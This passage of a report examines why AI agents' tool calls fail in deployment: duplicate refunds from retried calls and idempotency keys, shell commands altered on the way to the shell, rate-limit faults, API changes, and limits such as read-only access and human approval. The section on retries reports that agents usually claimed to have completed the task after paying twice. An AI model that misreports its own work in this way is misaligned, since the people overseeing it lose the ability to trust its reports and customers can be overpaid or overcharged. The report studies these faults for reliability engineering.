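A run counts as repaired if any attempt works, as in pass@k. In practice, someone would have to identify which attempt worked. Like other search methods, ReCommit doesn't suit refunds, because the shop can't undo them.

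### When a retry pays twice

A timeout shows only that the reply didn't arrive. Suppose the agent calls `create_refund`, the shop sends 49.90 euros, and the network then loses the reply. If the agent treats this as a temporary error and repeats the call, the customer receives 99.80 euros.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on such failures in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so Li could count duplicates even when the agent later reversed them. (Repeating a refund has no second effect in this simulation, so the double payments in the study are charges.) The six strongest models produced duplicates at very different rates, depending on what had happened:

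| What happened to the first request | What the agent received | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | Error 500 | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. The support agent could do this with `list_refunds`. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of these cases.

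The same check fails when the first request is still on its way, because the list does not show the refund yet. The agent repeats the call, and both requests take effect. A state check in the harness has the same weakness. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best model in this situation, produced duplicates in 25% of runs.

Li proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this if the delay has no known limit. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within ten minutes when the first request is lost, which requires sending a second request within that time. If the first request is instead delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, the agent has the same information during the first ten minutes, so it still sends the second request and the shop pays twice.

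Waiting longer works if the maximum delay is short and known. When requests took 90 seconds to arrive, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs right, with each action taking effect exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

A better solution is to make repetition harmless. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Developers can give a refund this property with an idempotency key:

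1. The harness or the model creates a unique key for this refund and sends it with the first call.
2. The server carries out the refund and stores the key with the result.
3. If a second call arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result without paying again.

The shop would add an argument for the key to its schema, and the call would look like this:

```json
{
  "order_id": "A1042",
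  "amount": 49.90,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "idempotency_key": "refund-A1042-kettle"
}
```

All copies of the request carry the same key, so only one can take effect, whether the first is lost, delayed or delivered twice.

In tests with four of the models, offering a key on every action that needed one lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. With no other change, the models used the keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when a model sent the first call without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and reusing it for every attempt at the same refund.

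Li also measured how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model, the harness and the tool's contract (what it accepts and guarantees). When a check could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. When no check could, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The choice between three production harnesses and a minimal one had almost no effect, at 3% and 0% in a separate test.

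A harness does matter if it repeats calls without telling the model. When Li added automatic retries of the kind many software libraries use by default, the share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated the call before the model could check. Automatic retries therefore suit lookups and actions with a key, but not other actions that change data. The same limit applies to Woo and colleagues' advice to repeat a call after a temporary error, which they tested without measuring duplicates.

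Li's task prompts included an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Removing it raised duplicates from 12% to 22% in situations where a check could have prevented them, with most of the increase among the weaker models. The instruction made almost no difference when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent received no error.

The shop can't rely on the agent to report a double payment, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. If a tool has no key and the outcome of a call is unclear, the safest course is to hand the case to an employee who can find out what happened. When the first request was still on its way, agents that never repeated the call avoided duplicates in 99% of runs.

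## Tool calls in deployed systems

Most of the error rates cited so far come from benchmarks, where a call usually reaches the tool exactly as the model wrote it. In deployed systems, other software can alter a call on the way, and the services behind the tools change their APIs, run short of capacity or reject expired credentials. These faults add to the model's own errors, and engineers often can't tell the two apart from an agent's log.

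### Commands altered on the way to the shell

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell tool, which takes a command as text and runs it on the developer's computer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether such commands arrive intact in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* They collected 47,828 shell calls that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex made on Windows for six developers at one company. The calls came from 261 sessions of ordinary work over 11 weeks.

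Each command passes through five stages:

1. The harness packs the call as structured data.
2. It wraps the command in text of its own and starts a shell.
3. The shell parses the command.
4. The operating system hands the arguments to the program that the command names.
5. That program parses its arguments.

Any stage can change the command. For example, `console.log("test")` may arrive as `console.log(test)`, which prints a variable named `test` instead of the word.

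Rerunning old commands would have been unsafe, so the researchers replaced the receiving program with one that only reported the text it received. They then used the original program's parser to determine whether a difference in the text would have changed the action.

Only some commands were at risk, such as those with pairs of backslashes, embedded blocks of text or quotation marks inside an argument. Of the 11,982 calls at risk, 1,199 changed (10.0% of that group and 2.5% of all calls).

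| Agent and shell | Calls at risk | Changed | Where the change occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Git Bash | 7,491 | 902 (12.0%) | The harness's wrapper |
| Claude Code, PowerShell | 2,407 | 125 (5.2%) | The handover of arguments to the program |
| Codex, PowerShell | 2,084 | 172 (8.3%) | The handover of arguments to the program |

In Git Bash, the shell launcher merged pairs of backslashes and truncated very long commands. The truncated commands failed with an error, but of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action with no error reported.

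The errors that did appear misled the agents. The sessions contained 426 parse errors from Bash or Python. Yang and colleagues traced 306 of them to changes along the path, 84 to commands the model had written wrongly, and 36 to another program that the command had started. In all 306 cases, the error message referred to the agent's own text, which had been correct. The agents recovered from 162 of these failures by retrying, which took two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after retrying and didn't retry the other 114. Each call that finally succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as a clean one. These figures are for individual calls, so an agent may still have finished some of the tasks in another way.

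The model wrote 84 commands incorrectly, less than 0.2% of all calls, which is consistent with the low rates of malformed calls in recent tests. The study doesn't measure valid but wrong commands, because it treats whatever the model wrote as the intended action.

The 10% rate may not hold for other developers. In Windows sessions from two developers outside the company, 7 of 657 at-risk calls changed. On Linux, none of 4,012 calls from nine developers changed, nor did any of 161,214 calls from the outside developers. Linux commands changed only where the harness altered them before Bash parsed them, for example by typing them into an interactive terminal that expands exclamation marks.

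A simple repair is for the harness to write the command to a file and have the shell read it, so that nothing parses the text before the shell does. In the last three weeks of the Windows study, the researchers sent 3,577 calls this way, including all 227 that would otherwise have been altered. None of those that ran was altered, and the extra step added a median of 4 milliseconds.

Failure reports can easily attribute such faults to the model by mistake. Yang and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of 102 failures, and it attributed 97 of them to the model that had written the calls. The reference labels, mostly from human annotators, attributed 56 to the path. Differences between inference providers can also be mistaken for model faults.

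### Rate limits, expired keys and dropped connections

An agent also depends on the API that serves its model. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses monitoring data from more than a thousand customers. In February 2026, 5% of their calls to models returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from exceeding a rate limit, the provider's cap on requests. In March, 2% returned an error, and rate limits caused almost a third of those. Rate limits therefore stopped about 3% of calls in February and 0.6% in March, while other errors fell only from about 2% to 1.4%.

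These are requests to a model, not tool calls, and many may have succeeded on a second attempt. But retries can add to the load that caused the errors if many agents hit a limit and try again at once. Datadog recommends queues, growing pauses between attempts and a cap on the calls one agent may make.

AgentChaos, a test tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, imitates such faults. It intercepts the model API's responses and replaces them with errors, empty text or truncated output, in four patterns:

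| Pattern | Real fault | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| One call fails | Brief network fault | Repeat the call |
| Each call fails with 30% probability | Unstable connection | Repeat the call, within a limit |
| The first three calls fail | Burst of requests over a rate limit | Wait, then repeat |
| Every call fails | Expired API key | Stop and renew the key |

Tan and colleagues tested five agent systems with four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults lowered MapCoder's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by an average of 48.61 points. MapCoder passes its work through a fixed series of steps. AutoGen, in which several agents converse, lost 19.44 points. A single agent with tools lost 0.87 points on a different benchmark, so its figure isn't comparable.

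MapCoder lost the most with every model, but the order of the other three systems tested on HumanEval varied. The project's results therefore don't support the statement on its page that the systems rank in the same order with every model.

Truncated responses did more damage than outright errors, which agents usually detected and retried. People also find truncation hard to identify, because it looks like poor work by the model. It was correctly diagnosed 4.3% of the time.

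*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar split when it altered tool results instead of model responses. Across five agent set-ups, agents passed about nine in ten tests in which the tool failed, but only about half of those in which it returned bad data. Kraishan's and ToolMaze's results on silent errors are consistent with this.

A company that asks a language model to explain its failed runs cannot reliably tell model errors from outside faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested language models on monitoring data from 275 runs covering ten kinds of injected fault, and reports low accuracy in both naming and locating the fault. In a related test by Bi and colleagues, the best model working alone, GPT-5.1, had an accuracy of 18.15%.

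### When an API changes

Suppose a shop's developers rename the `item_id` filter in `list_refunds` to `product_id`, but the agent's tool definition keeps the old name. A strict API rejects the call, and the agent can learn about the change from the error. A lenient API ignores the unknown filter and returns every refund on the order. If a customer requests a refund for a kettle and the shop has already refunded a mug from the same order, the agent may mistake the mug's refund for the kettle's and refuse a legitimate request.

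*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) includes this fault in its benchmark through an API that drops the last filter in a request. This causes a silent error that automatic retries don't catch.

An MCP harness can request the current tool definitions with `tools/list`, which keeps the names up to date. But a new definition also changes the model's prompt, which may change its calls. Decagon, which sells customer service agents, warns in *Getting the most out of MCP* that prompt edits, new models and schema updates can affect tool calls without developers noticing right away. The company tests whether an agent picks the right tool and builds the right arguments, and when a definition changes, it reruns the tests that depend on it.

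### Live servers in MCP-Atlas

Tests on live services can include some of these faults without injecting them. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real MCP servers, which can return rate limits, temporary errors and mismatched schema versions. The prompts didn't name any tools. Each task offered 6 to 37 tools, of which the model needed 2 to 8. A second model graded the final answer against a list of facts.

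Muse Spark passed the most tasks, 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%. Software that used a language model assigned each of about 6,900 failures a main cause:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| **Tool calls** | **36.7%** |
| Made no tool call | 10.5% |
| Failed to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Wrote malformed parameters | 6.9% |
| **Other work by the model** | **63.3%** |
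| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Misread a tool's response | 7.6% |
| Invented facts, reasoned wrongly or broke a constraint | 9.9% |

The models failed about 35% of all runs, so malformed parameters were the main cause of failure in about 2.4% of runs.

Stopping too early accounted for 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures but only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's. A larger share of GPT-5.5's failures came from misunderstanding the task or combining the results incorrectly.

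None of the categories covers a fault in the server. If a rate limit interrupts a run and the model doesn't recover, the failure counts against the model. The 10.3% for failed recovery is the closest estimate of the share of cases involving an outside fault, but it also includes errors caused by the model's own calls. Bandi and colleagues fixed the version of each server and restarted it between evaluations, so an agent in the test encounters less API change than it would over months of use.

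### Few steps, narrow tools and human approval

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, asking how teams cope with unreliable agents. Their main analysis covers the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so most percentages are based on 30 to 70 answers.

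The deployed agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. Short runs limit how far errors can accumulate, because a person can correct the result before the agent continues. Of the 20 teams in the interviews, 16 fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an AI agent for insurance always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. It worked independently only within each step.

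Teams also restricted what an agent could do at each step:

- **Read-only access.** One agent investigates technical incidents and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the production system.
- **Checks in a sandbox.** Agents that write code or configurations work in an isolated copy, and their changes have to pass rule-based checks before they reach production.
- **Wrapper APIs.** The agent can call only a simplified interface that hides the details of the production system.
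- **The user's own permissions.** The agent can access only what the person it works for can access.
- **Human approval.** The agent proposes an action, and an expert approves it before it runs.

Software companies build similar limits into their tools. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling technical incidents, offers 55 tools on its MCP server. According to PagerDuty's *Tools Overview*, only the 37 read-only tools are on by default, and customers have to turn on the 18 that change data.

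Permission to use a tool can still be too broad. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production*, a customer asks to change the address on account 123, but a typo in a support ticket leads the agent to update account 132. The update succeeds because the agent may edit any account. The foundation recommends a permission that covers one change to one account and then expires. For the kettle, the shop could issue a permission to refund at most 49.90 euros on order A1042.

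Limiting the number of tools helps the model choose between them. Prime Video's agents became unreliable at choosing tools as their shared server grew to hundreds of them, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes the same problem with tools that work well alone but make an agent less effective together. Datadog therefore offers a small core set of tools and lets customers add specialised groups, but customers have to predict which tools their agent will need.

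### Reliability compared with other barriers

Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in developing agents. In their survey, 38% of practitioners ranked "core technical performance" as their first priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But core technical performance includes robustness and scalability as well as reliability, and a priority during development may not be what keeps a company from using an agent.

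Studies from 2026 put more weight on the difficulty of checking an agent's work. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and found four recurring barriers:

- giving the agent the right context
- poor performance on the company's own material
- output that varies between runs, which makes it hard to certify an agent for use
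- confidentiality of data

In production, the companies reached only the lower levels of a six-level scale, although four went further in experiments. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of teams that build software engineering agents, lists six challenges, including unreliable evaluation and instability after model updates. Pan and colleagues also describe a team that kept an old model running because the new one broke its workflows.

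A team that can't measure an agent's errors can't show that the agent is safe to use, even if it seldom fails. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, 15 of 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers. An LLM agent's mistakes in insurance work may be discovered only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

Many companies use agents despite their errors. About a quarter of the systems in the survey served from tens of thousands to more than a million people a day. Of the practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or human work, 83% preferred the agent. Most of these systems served people who could notice a mistake, and 52% of the users were the company's employees. Most teams could also wait minutes for a result, which left time for checks and retries.

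Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle in this group, because the teams considered the price of running a model negligible next to the wages of the experts it assists, except for very large workloads. Security is harder to rank, since 69% of systems in the survey retrieved confidential data, yet the interviewed teams gave priority to output quality. Five of the 20 teams had to restrict their agents to fit older systems and their security and compliance rules. Many restrictions protect against both errors and attacks. For example, an agent with read-only access can't issue a wrong refund, whether it misreads an order or follows an instruction hidden in a customer's message.

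Poor reliability therefore seems to limit agents' autonomy more than their adoption. But this conclusion comes from teams whose agents reached production or a pilot. Pan and colleagues' main analysis doesn't include companies that abandoned their agents because of errors, cost or security, and companies seldom publish failed projects. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and nearly all the interviewed teams are in the Americas.

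Vendors publish selectively. Datadog's press release presents around 5% as the general error rate for calls to models, with nearly 60% of errors due to capacity limits. Both figures are from February, and the full report also includes much lower figures for March.

Outsiders can rarely check such claims because the records of real calls contain private data. In Yang and colleagues' study of nine Linux developers, only the verdict on each call left the developers' machines, not the command. Some faults become public only because a company's engineers investigate and publish them, as happened with the reply schema that stopped a trade-enquiry agent from calling its tools.

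The most serious gap is that none of these sources measures how often deployed agents make valid but wrong calls, such as a refund request for the wrong amount. Datadog counts error codes, Yang and colleagues assume each command was the intended one, and the surveys record practitioners' opinions.
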